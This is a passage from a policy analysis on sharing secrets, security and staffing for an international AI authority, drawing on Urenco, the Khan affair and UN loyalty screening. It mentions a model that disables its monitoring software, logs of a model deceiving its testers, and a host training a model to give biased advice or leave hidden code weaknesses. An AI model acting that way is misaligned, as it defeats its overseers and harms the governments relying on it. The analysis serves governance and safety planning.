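The file gives two versions of Khan's clearance. In one, he was cleared only for Restricted, the lowest grade, and managers gave him Secret papers because of a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch had cleared him for Secret. In both, the Dutch had not consulted their partners. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the British parliament that citizens of countries outside the three partners had always needed the Joint Committee's express agreement to see confidential information, and that nobody had sought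 it for Khan (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 December 1979 vol 976 cc554-71*, 1979).

Khan's case supports nationality checks much better than the cases of the wartime atomic spies do, because a rule that singled out foreigners would have triggered a review of him. It is less clear that the review would have stopped him. Nonproarchive found no sign in the file that he took the job in order to steal, and suggests that India's 1974 nuclear test may have changed his mind. In 1972 the three governments might have approved him as a well-qualified metallurgist from a country that worried nobody.

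Nonproarchive also notes that Dutch managers relied on security clearances for a purpose clearances were not designed for. Clearance checks assess whether a person can keep secrets, but not necessarily whether the person's home country badly wants a particular technology, and the country's interest may change after the check. An AI authority should therefore repeat its checks when a government's interests change, as well as on fixed dates.

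### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, noticed that something was wrong. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review of how the government treated him, reconstructs what he did:

1. In mid-1975 Khan asked Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman made two anonymous calls to a director's secretary at FDO's parent company to report his suspicions about a foreign colleague.
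2. In 1976 he told his supervisor, in careful terms, that he was surprised at what the colleague could see.
3. In September 1976, after Khan had gone, he gave the details to the parent company's directors and an officer of the Dutch security service.
4. In 1977 he showed FDO's directors a letter in which Khan, now in Pakistan, asked him for photographs of secret equipment. Veerman later told the security service that a director had suggested burning it.

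FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, saying it had too little work for him. A Dutch whistleblowers' authority later concluded that his reports were probably connected to his dismissal.

FDO had moved Khan off centrifuge work in 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December. The treaty required the Dutch to report a suspected leak of jointly developed secrets to the Joint Committee "without delay". But the committee received its first report, an interim one, in June 1979, nearly three years after Veerman met the security officer, and only after the British had asked for a report because of press stories. Lamont said the Dutch had given no satisfactory explanation.

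The delay mattered because Khan was still buying equipment. Pakistan bought 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges, as well as inverters, which control the speed of the motors. Britain had no export controls on suitable inverters until November 1978. If the Dutch had warned their partners in 1976, British officials might have understood sooner why Pakistan wanted the inverters.

### What he took and who received it

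A secret Dutch report of July 1979 concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge held at FDO, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005). *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), a statement by the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, lists four designs he may have taken. The newest was the 4-M, which the Dutch were still developing. The trade publication *Nuclear Fuel* found that the P-1, a Pakistani centrifuge later sold to Iran and Libya, closely resembled the 4-M in some details.

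Khan admitted in 2004 that he had passed nuclear secrets to Libya, North Korea and Iran. Trevor Edwards, a British inspector who had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s, recognized Iran's centrifuges at once. According to the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), the centrifuges matched the ones he remembered to the millimeter. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without Khan's network. A design stolen in the 1970s was still valuable to a new buyer decades later.

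### The inquiry and the trial

A working group from several Dutch ministries finished its inquiry in October 1979. The government gave its partners the report in confidence but showed its own parliament an edited version that omitted the 4-M. It released the full report only in December 2005, according to the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

In 1981 Dutch prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into Khan and two companies, one of them FDO. They issued no arrest warrant because Pakistan would not have handed him over, as Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo* explains. In November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. The charge concerned only two letters asking a former colleague for centrifuge details, not the designs he had seen at work.

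An appeal court overturned even that conviction on a technicality. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, said in a 2006 debate that officials had sent the summons to the wrong address, and complained that the case file had disappeared. Former prime minister Ruud Lubbers had suggested that the CIA was involved in letting Khan go free, but the justice minister had told the members that he knew of no source for this.

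Some of the lost designs were German, but under the treaty only the Netherlands could investigate and prosecute, so the other two governments could do no more than offer evidence. The members of an AI authority would be wise to keep the right to join any investigation, especially when a leak could embarrass the government of the country where it happened.

The Joint Committee decided in September 1979 that its rules were adequate in principle. This was fair, since Khan's managers had broken an existing rule. The Committee also asked security experts to improve some details and required each country's security authorities to report regularly on whether they were following the rules. But this left the reporting to the officials who would have the most to hide after another failure.

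### Machines the host may not open

Urenco's technology later spread to two more countries under a stricter arrangement called "black box" supply. A specialist company, now the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), makes the centrifuges and supplies them sealed. The plant's operator connects them to pipes and power, and learns how much they produce but not what is inside. When a machine fails, the operator normally shuts it off and leaves it sealed.

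Each expansion needed its own treaty:

- The Treaty of Washington, signed in July 1992, allowed classified information about a planned American plant to enter the United States. Urenco says its purpose was to apply the same conditions there as under the Treaty of Almelo. The plant is at Eunice, New Mexico.
- The Treaty of Cardiff, signed in July 2005, let the French company Areva, now Orano, buy half of ETC and use its machines in France.
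- A further treaty of 2011, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2011), dealt with ETC's part in the American plant.

The French company Orano runs centrifuges made by a company it half owns, but it has no right to learn their design. In an AI program, a partner could likewise house sealed hardware containing the model weights, and its staff could use the model without being able to copy it. AI security experts have proposed tamper-resistant weight modules that would work in much this way.

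The seals on Urenco's machines have not faced a very hard test. France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment experience, so they had little to gain by breaking a treaty with allies to look inside. A host would also gain far more from opening a weight module, which holds a finished model, than from opening a centrifuge.

### Britain's military request

Unanimity protects a member only on the subjects that the treaty lists, and one of the gaps became important in 2026. On 29 June, Urenco announced that Britain had asked for its help in making fuel for military reactors. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains why the treaties probably allow this:

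- The Almelo treaty forbids Urenco's plants to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but does not mention submarine fuel.
- It forbids members to use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, but a military plant would not be commercial.
- The Joint Committee has no explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member.

The panel thinks Britain's most practical option is to build a separate plant with ETC's machines. Britain's partners could block this by having their representatives at ETC vote against the sale, but the panel expects them to agree. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that when the governments founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for defense, and that the company had to cooperate. As of July, Germany had made no public statement.

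A member of an AI authority might want to adapt the shared model for its own armed forces, and could likewise argue that nothing forbade it. The partners would do better to specify in the treaty what each may do alone.

### How far an AI program resembles Urenco

Urenco is good evidence that governments can merge secret programs and keep the result running for more than 50 years. But the three governments' programs had reached a similar stage, so each had something to offer and would have lost out by not joining. The treaty therefore gave each the right to an equal stake. In the illustrative case, one host has the model, the chips and most of the experience, so it would be much less willing than the Urenco governments were to let any one of eight partners block a decision.

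Unanimity also gets harder to reach as a group grows. If each member independently had a 95 percent chance of approving a proposal, three members would all agree 86 percent of the time, and nine only 63 percent. An authority of nine might require unanimity for a few questions, such as admitting a new member or letting the weights leave its sites, and decide the rest by a two-thirds vote.

A similar theft of AI would also be harder to detect. Pakistan had to buy thousands of parts to use Khan's designs, and each purchase gave another government a chance to notice. A thief with a copied model would have much less to buy. An AI authority would therefore need to hear of a suspected leak within hours, and its members would need direct access to one another's security logs so that no government could withhold the news.

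## Releasing classified research findings to partner states

Under the Almelo treaty, only the country that supplied a secret file can lower its classification. This suited Urenco because all three governments had supplied files and wanted to see one another's. In the illustrative case, the host would have produced nearly all the secret findings, so the other eight governments would need its permission to read the evidence they were voting on.

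### What partners would need to read

A secret AI program would probably classify at least five kinds of findings:

| Finding | Why the host would keep it secret | What partners need to judge safety |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | They would help a reader build a rival model | What the training rewarded and what data it used, but not the full recipe |
| Software flaws the model found | Attackers could exploit them before anyone fixed them | How many there are, how serious they are, and patches for the partners' own systems |
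| Weapons-related test results | The model's answers could help someone build a weapon | How much the model helped and whether its safeguards held |
| Intelligence on rival programs | It could expose a spy or an intercepted channel | The conclusion and how confident the analysts are |
| Evidence of the model's own failures | It could embarrass the program or show how to defeat the safeguards | Nearly everything, including logs and failed tests |

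The most important findings to release are those about failures. If a model had deceived its testers, a partner government told only that the model passed after further training could not tell whether the problem had gone away. Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, forbids officials to classify information in order to hide an error or prevent embarrassment. But an official could usually find another reason to classify a description of a failure, because it nearly always contains something useful to an attacker.

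Partner states can learn little from test scores unless they know the method and the pass mark. The White House order of June 2026 keeps both secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share the pass mark with developers only "as appropriate". The order did not classify the review framework, but an official told Axios that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it. A treaty that promised partners only the unclassified findings would therefore let the host withhold those too.

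A government can also restrict findings that it used to publish. Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026) reported that in June the White House told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models and to send the results through internal channels. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) said the halt would last until officials had put the June order into effect. Any foreign government that relied on those reports stopped receiving them, as did everyone else.

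The arrangements for sharing with allies are vague. The order's clearinghouse for software flaws brings together federal agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, but the order does not mention foreign governments. NSPM-11, the White House directive on AI in national security, calls for a strategy from the secretary of state to share intelligence on foreign AI with allies, again "as appropriate". Sharing is difficult even when no foreigners are involved. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better channels for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports among AI companies, industry and government second in importance for AI security.

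### How a release would work

Originator control is the rule that nobody may pass on classified information without the consent of the agency or government that produced it. If the United States were the host, a safety report would reach the partners roughly like this:

1. The writers mark each paragraph with its classification level and any limits on who may read it. One common marking, NOFORN, bars all foreign readers. The report as a whole takes the strictest marking of any paragraph in it.
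2. Reviewers trace each classified paragraph to its sources and ask each originator for consent.
3. If an originator refuses, the reviewers delete the passage or rewrite it in more general terms. Intelligence agencies often prepare for this by writing a shareable summary below a "tear line" and keeping the details above it.
4. A disclosure official decides which of the eight governments may have the result.
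5. Each government receives it on condition that it does not pass it on.

In the United States, an agency's head can overrule its reviewers, and the Director of National Intelligence can order the release of intelligence after consulting the agency that produced it. An interagency panel hears some appeals about classification, and the president can overrule the panel.

A president cannot consent to a release on behalf of another country. If French intelligence had supplied a fact, the United States could release it against France's wishes only by breaking a promise, and France might then stop sharing intelligence. Restricted Data is also harder to release because Congress wrote separate rules for it, and partner governments have no vote at any step of the release process.

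### How one paragraph can block a safety report

Suppose the program's testers discover that the model can disable the software that monitors it. Of the 200 paragraphs in their report, 199 cover the program's own tests. The other paragraph describes how a rival laboratory has learned to trigger the same behavior from outside. That information comes from a French intelligence report that France, which is not one of the nine members, gave only to the United States.

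The whole report cannot be released until France agrees or the reviewers remove that paragraph. But the French information in it is the main reason the report recommends keeping the model off outside networks. Without it, the eight partners would see a weakness that only the program's testers had ever triggered. They might reasonably vote to deploy the model, and the host's representative could not tell them why that was a mistake.

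A report with more sources would be less likely to get consent from every originator. If it drew on 12 originators and each independently had a 90 percent chance of consenting, the chance that all of them would consent would be 28 percent.

A reviewer who checks a report one paragraph at a time can also release a secret, because paragraphs that are harmless separately may reveal it together. In 1979 the Department of Energy sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a judge temporarily blocked it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Morland had used public sources and interviews, but the government objected to ideas that nobody had previously published together.

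The authority could avoid some of these problems by having its testers write reports for release from the start, with the program's own evidence in the main report and any outside intelligence in an annex. Each member could also name one or two cleared readers who may see the full report and tell their government whether the annex changes the conclusion. France would still have to approve those readers, but it might do so more readily than it would approve releasing the annex to nine governments.

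### The legal status of AI secrets

American law has no equivalent of Restricted Data for AI. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no agency can impose a classification scheme on AI research unless Congress passes a new law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher do not think the Defense Production Act gives that permission, because Congress wrote it to secure defense supplies, not to stop people from publishing.

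A new law would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts presume that the government may not forbid publication in advance, with an exception only for a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect training algorithms to count as protected speech, because people write them and discuss them with one another, but think weights probably do not, because they are instructions to a machine. The *Progressive* case might have settled whether the government can ban publication of privately discovered secrets, but the government dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule, as If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* notes.

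Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify scientific information that bears on national security if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, so an agency or its contractor could keep a national AI program's findings, such as a new training method, secret today. The order does not cover a company or university that discovers the same method with its own money. The government could try export controls, or a secrecy order if the inventor applied for a patent, but it has no general power to stop the discoverer from disclosing the method.

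Nuclear information is the exception because Restricted Data includes private discoveries. Zhang and Henderson argue that the category could cover a weapon design that a model generated from public sources, and even a model's published weights if anyone could extract the design from them.

The nuclear pages of a safety report may already fall under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts sharing nuclear data with other nations. Britain's 1958 agreement with the United States might cover some of those pages, but none of the other seven partners has an agreement as broad.

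Congress does not seem to have changed this since Mark and Scher wrote. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 23 July, would make companies disclose more, since it would require large developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The lack of such a law would make a transfer easier in one way, because a president could release most AI findings to eight governments without asking Congress. The next president could stop the releases just as easily. After the transfer, the authority would be the originator of any new findings. If it gave them to the United States in confidence, they would count as foreign government information under American rules, and the United States would need the authority's consent to pass them on.

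The nine governments would still need a common rule for private research in their own countries. The model treaty on If Anyone Builds It would let an international secretariat change which research it supervises and which it bans. That would be quicker than having nine legislatures amend their laws, but each legislature would first have to agree to enforce the secretariat's decisions.

### Know-how in people's heads

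A release procedure works on documents, and much of what a program knows is not in documents. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, examined how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such insights. Their five security levels are meant to stop the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for model weights, and each level includes the ones below it:

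| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test versions of models, monitoring of important devices |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments and sensitivity labels, screening of new staff, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, strict travel rules, planted false information to trace leaks |
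| ISL5 | Nobody working in more than one top compartment, government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, living quarters on site |

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ISL4 and ISL5 would change how an organization works and might need government help. Most experts with a background in intelligence considered soundproofed and shielded rooms essential, while some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

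Model weights are easier to guard than research findings because they are a large file that can stay on a few servers, while a good idea may take only a few sentences to explain. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They worried most about human contact, including employees who let something slip at a conference or over a drink, and a limit on outgoing data would not prevent such leaks.

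Some of the knowledge is hard to hand over because engineers may not have written down why they abandoned a method or which warning signs they watch for during a training run. Partner states would probably have to send their own researchers to work alongside the program's engineers for months.

Strict compartments would make this harder. At ISL5, no researcher could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so perhaps no one on staff could explain the whole system to a visitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this rule suits AI research poorly because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Safety testers need to do the same. An authority might therefore accept somewhat lower security for a small joint safety team and apply the strictest rules to the people who design training methods.

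### What the Army published in 1945

The Manhattan Project offers a precedent for deciding what to release. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army published a detailed account of the project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. General Groves had commissioned it the year before to give the public the basic facts and to make clear to his staff what they could and could not discuss.

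Smyth and his reviewers had written rules for this. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. It also had to be fairly harmless, which it could be in any of four ways:

- Competent scientists already knew it.
- They could work it out once they knew that the bomb had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- A team of 15 in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year.

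The Smyth Report explained a lot of physics but very little about how the bomb itself worked. The Quebec Agreement required Britain's consent to publish it. James Chadwick had doubts, but the British agreed fairly quickly, since only two governments were involved and one of them was eager to publish.

The reviewers of the Smyth Report missed a sentence in the first printing about an unexpected "poisoning" effect that could stop a reactor from running. The editors cut it from the book edition a month later, which could only draw the attention of anyone who compared the two versions. The Soviet Union soon published a translation. The report must have saved Soviet scientists some effort by confirming which methods had worked, but their spies had already supplied much more, so the report's separate effect is hard to measure.

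Groves then asked a committee of senior project scientists, led by the physicist Richard Tolman, what else to release. The committee thought open research would strengthen the United States in the long run but accepted that secrecy had some value in the short run. It sorted the project's findings into those to release at once, those to release later and those to keep secret. The first declassification guide followed in early 1946. It listed topics, so a reviewer who knew the field could check a paper against the list without taking each decision to Groves. Britain and Canada later helped revise the rules at meetings including the 1947 conference Fuchs attended.

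An AI authority could use the same method. If the nine governments agreed on a topic guide before the transfer, reviewers could clear most reports without seeking consent. Groves's one-year test would need changing because AI methods spread faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, so each topic should have an expiry date, after which the originator must justify keeping it secret. The guide could also allow more disclosure than Smyth's rules, which were for a report that anyone could read, including the Soviet Union, because the authority would be writing only for eight partners.

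### Whether disclosure would create rivals

The host's main objection to releasing findings is that a partner might use them to build its own model. The concern appears serious. According to RAND's figures, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a host whose secret methods were two years ahead of the public ones would need only an eighth as much computing power. A partner with 62,500 chips, an even share of the half of the program's chips located abroad, could use those methods to match an outsider using public methods on 500,000 chips.

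Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give a thief one working model, while stolen insights let the thief build new ones for years. They add that an insight is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to use it. Most of the eight partners would have some of each, so they would be more capable of misusing a training method than most thieves, which should worry a host even more.

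Withholding everything also carries risks. Britain built a bomb after the United States cut it off, and a partner state that had to vote on an AI model it could not examine would have a similar reason to start its own program. It would also have less reason to warn the authority about dangers it found in that program. RAND calls the question of which insights developers should share highly contested and takes no position on it.

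The conflict is smaller for the evidence that partners need most. A log of a model deceiving its testers may contain hints about how the model was trained, but it would help a rival much less than the training code would. The host could therefore release records of failures and test results to all eight partners from the first day. It could withhold the full training recipe until each partner had placed its own large data centers under the authority's rules. A partner that wanted to build a rival in secret would then have far fewer chips to use.

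## Whether existing staff would serve an international authority

A training recipe is of limited use without engineers who know how to follow it. The authority would need most of the 2,000 people in the illustrative case to keep working throughout the transfer. Some might leave. Others might stay but take orders from their own governments, and a few might sabotage the handover or leak secrets to speed it up. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. For example, offering foreign engineers the host's citizenship would help keep them but also tie them more closely to the host.

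### Staff who leave

A few departures could do a lot of damage. Suppose the program has 100 jobs, each of which only three people understand, and each person has a 20 percent chance of leaving in the first year. Any particular job has a 0.8 percent chance of losing all three people, but there is a 55 percent chance that at least one of the 100 jobs will.

That calculation assumes that people decide independently, and at OpenAI they did not. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff. Employees acted partly out of loyalty to Altman, but many also stood to gain from a planned share sale. Staff in a secret program would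 have less power because they could not lawfully take classified work to a new employer, though they could still stop working.

People also leave when a program's purpose changes. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and many of the senior scientists returned to universities soon after the war. Engineers who joined a national AI program to serve their country might also leave if they had to work for nine governments.

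MacAskill expects an international project to attract people who would hesitate to work for one government, and he writes in his Forethought note that they would also be more willing to put up with strict security. This is plausible for new recruits. But the existing staff of a secret national program have already agreed to work for one government, so his argument probably applies to people who chose not to join it.

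No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would work for several governments. The nearest evidence concerns work for the Pentagon. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Only about a dozen resigned, but Google did not renew the contract. In a survey published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most of the American AI professionals surveyed were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded work. Fewer people may therefore leave than public protest suggests. The host could get better evidence by polling its own staff anonymously before signing the treaty.

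### Staff who answer to their own government

International organizations have a standard rule against divided loyalty. Article 100 of the Charter of the United Nations forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. According to UN Today, new staff swear an oath to the same effect. The United States supported these provisions in 1945, and for several years it neither recommended nor cleared Americans for UN jobs.

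In the fall of 1949, the State Department began secretly telling the UN's secretary-general, Trygve Lie, which American employees and applicants it suspected of communism. *Circular airgram*, a secret message from Acting Secretary of State Matthews to 62 diplomatic posts in February 1953, describes how the arrangement worked. Because of American secrecy rules, Lie received only the briefest comments. He did not think he could dismiss people for being communists, so he had to find other grounds.

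In 1952 a federal grand jury and two congressional subcommittees investigated Americans at the UN. The grand jury indicted nobody. Laugier, in the French newspaper article *Le secrétariat des Nations Unies*, complained that Secretary-General Lie had let American investigators work inside UN buildings. Lie dismissed several employees who refused to say whether they were communists, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. According to Time, three lawyers he consulted advised him to dismiss active members of the US Communist Party.

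President Truman made the screening official on 9 January 1953. As later amended, the text in the National Archives' *Executive Order 10422* (1953) set out this procedure:

1. The secretary-general sends Washington the name of every American whom the UN employs or is considering.
2. Officials search the files of the FBI and other agencies. For some short-term jobs they search only the State Department's files.
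3. If they find anything "derogatory", the FBI carries out a full investigation.
4. A loyalty board offers the person a hearing and decides whether there is "a reasonable doubt" about their loyalty to the US government.
5. The State Department sends the board's opinion to the secretary-general, who makes the final decision.

Formally, the last step preserved the UN's independence. But Matthews warned that if the General Assembly blocked the arrangement, Congress would probably cut off funds or make it a crime for Americans to take UN jobs without clearance. Canada, the Netherlands, France, India and four other countries had reservations about the lawyers' advice, and some delegates feared that it would leave UN staff subject to orders from their own governments. Matthews expected most members to agree only if they were convinced that they would otherwise lose American support. The US was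 then paying a third of the regular UN budget. A host that supplied half of an AI authority's chips would have at least as much influence over its hiring as the US had over the UN's.

The UN's court for staff disputes gave the dismissed Americans some protection. It awarded eleven of them a total of $179,420, according to *Judicial Decisions on the Law of International Organizations*. The US argued that the General Assembly could refuse to pay the awards, but in July 1954 the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to three that it could not (The Press, *Dismissals by UN*, 1954). An AI authority should have a similar court, with the power to make binding awards, before it hires anyone.

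The screening lasted until American courts stopped it. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that the order violated the First Amendment when applied to a doctor seeking work at the World Health Organization. In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the whole order. William Hinton, a farmer who wrote books about China, had advised a UN grasslands project in Inner Mongolia for three years and received a clearance each time. His fourth clearance took about 20 months, and he lost that year's job. The injunction, quoted in *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, barred the government from advising international organizations on the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen".

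The Hinton judgment shows how an advisory opinion can work as a veto. By 1963 the UN had dismissed only one person on loyalty grounds, but it often decided not to hire applicants after hearing from the US government, and it did not put Americans on the payroll until investigations of them were complete. The government also argued that without screening, an organization might wrongly assume that an American on a "balanced" team represented American interests. Under Article 100, however, no member of the team was supposed to represent a government.

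An AI authority could not ban national screening, because it would need each member to vet its own citizens. The judge left room for a narrower program. He objected that the 1953 order covered every job, however harmless, and punished people for their politics. Screening only staff with access to the weights or training code, and only for evidence of spying or foreign pressure, would have a much better chance in court. The treaty could also require a government that refused a clearance to explain its decision to a panel from several member states.

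The Soviet Union, like the US, was suspected of treating UN staff as its own. In 1956 Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld dismissed Viktor Petrov, a Soviet translator, for activities outside his official duties, according to the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Press Release No. 2447* (1956). An international authority would have particular trouble with its security staff, who would mostly come from the host country's services. Constantin notes that Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. Such people are useful against foreign spies, but the partners would want guards from other countries working beside them.

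### Staff who campaign, resist or leak

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb wanted their country to give up sole control of it. In June 1945 seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the government that an arms race would follow unless countries agreed on international control. In July Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures there on a petition urging restraint in using the bomb. After Hiroshima, scientists at several sites formed associations that joined to form the Federation of American Scientists. They lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States and for an international authority.

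The campaigners mostly used lawful methods. A few wartime spies also said they feared an American monopoly, but the federation soon had roughly 3,000 members, so supporting international control was very weak evidence that someone was a spy. A security officer who treated every supporter of a transfer as a suspect would spend most of their effort on innocent people and drive away those most willing to work for the authority.

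The 1954 hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance showed that a government could remove a scientist without proving him disloyal. Oppenheimer had helped write the 1946 plan for international ownership and later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1952 he chaired a State Department panel that advised against the bomb's first test. After a four-week hearing, a three-man board found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, that he lose his clearance. The dissenter, the chemist Ward Evans, called denying him clearance "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision by four votes to one, a day before the clearance was due to expire. The Energy Department canceled the decision in 2022.

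Oppenheimer did have communist associations in the 1930s, and he had admitted lying to wartime security officers. But the government had known about most of this for years and had kept using him. The charges against him also included his advice on the hydrogen bomb, which showed other scientists that unwelcome advice could end their careers. Engineers at an AI authority would have the same worry if the host could cancel their clearances for reporting a flaw in the model or supporting the partners in a dispute.

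*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

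Staff have also gone public. Axios' *AI+* (2026) described AI experts quitting in protest in February, and Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher's claim in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anonymous sources and people who resign are not a representative sample of staff, and these companies are not secret programs. But the reports suggest that concerns about safety would influence how staff reacted to a transfer. Those who distrusted their executives might welcome public control, while those who wanted training to stop would be less pleased with a project like MacAskill's, which aims to build superintelligence eventually.

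A day later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a different disagreement. According to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that this expectation is very common in AI safety circles, although not everyone there thinks it is good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

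An engineer who thought a very capable model would govern better than people might feel little loyalty to a vote by nine governments. There is no evidence that anyone has disobeyed an employer because of this view, and questioning staff about their philosophy would repeat the mistakes of the 1953 order. The authority would do better to require two people for every important operation on the weights, regardless of their views. It should also give staff a lawful way to take safety concerns to all nine governments. If the only official channel ran through the host, an employee who thought the host was hiding something would be much more tempted to leak.

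### Contracts, pay and secrecy duties

The authority could borrow staff from member governments (secondment) or employ them directly. Secondment is quicker, and people are more likely to come if they can return to their old jobs. American law already lets federal employees work for international organizations, generally for up to five years, with a right to return. But the lending government still controls their careers. In 1983 Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the UN, asked for asylum in the United States. The UN barred him from its buildings and let his contract run out that December, and its staff court upheld the decision. A sensible compromise would be to borrow technicians and inspectors but directly employ anyone who could copy the weights or change the training code.

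Staff would face the least disruption if a contractor remained their employer, because their contracts would not change. But if they owned shares in the contractor, they would profit from decisions they were supposed to judge impartially. For example, MacAskill's draft treaty lets the members vote to transfer intellectual property to a private company, and that company's staff would have a reason to favor the transfer. Paying staff cash bonuses over several years instead of shares would avoid the conflict.

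Ordinary international salaries would not be enough to keep existing staff. The UN bases its professional pay on US federal civil service pay, which is far below what leading AI researchers earn. Paying 300 key people an extra $2 million a year each would cost $600 million a year. That is a lot for an international body, but each year's bonuses would equal only 2 percent of the $30 billion that the program's 1 million chips would cost at $30,000 each. Higher pay would do less to retain people who object to the transfer on principle.

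Citizenship is a more awkward inducement because it would turn international staff into the host's citizens. MacAskill suggests that partner countries could threaten to ban their citizens from American AI projects if the US refused to share control. A host could keep those engineers by offering them its own passport, which would also make them eligible to apply for its clearances. A right to live in any of the nine countries would be better, because no single government could then threaten to deport someone who disobeyed it. It would also help the Chinese researcher in the illustrative case, although it would not protect her parents in China from pressure.

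Non-compete terms, which stop departing employees from joining a rival, would be hard to use at AI companies in California, where state law voids nearly all of them. A treaty or federal law might override that, but paying people to stay out of the field for a year would probably cause less resentment. A year's delay could work fairly well because research knowledge goes out of date quickly. At the pace in RAND's figures, better public methods would cut the computing power needed for a given result by about 65 percent in that year. This would make a departing researcher's secrets less valuable, though some would keep their value for much longer.

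Secrecy duties would need to change in two ways. Americans with clearances sign lifelong agreements with their own government, so an American engineer who explained the training code to a Dutch colleague could be breaking the law. The host government would have to let its staff share secrets with the authority's cleared employees. The other eight governments would need a way to punish leaks by staff who had gone home. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, Europe's civil nuclear organization, offers good wording for this. It binds staff to secrecy even after they leave, and it requires each member to treat a breach as an offense against its own secrets and to prosecute it if another member asks.

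### A model that favors one state

AI models now do much of the work that such contracts cover. Anthropic said that its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) put the figure at over 90 percent in September. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) added that the company relied heavily on its strongest models for coding and for generating data. An authority with models like these could keep operating after losing more engineers, but it would also depend on models that the host had trained and that no oath or employment contract would bind.

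The host could train the model to favor the host's interests, for example to give other governments slightly worse advice or to leave weaknesses in code that only the host knew about. Some bias might also be accidental, since a model learns from the data its builders collect and the behavior they reward.

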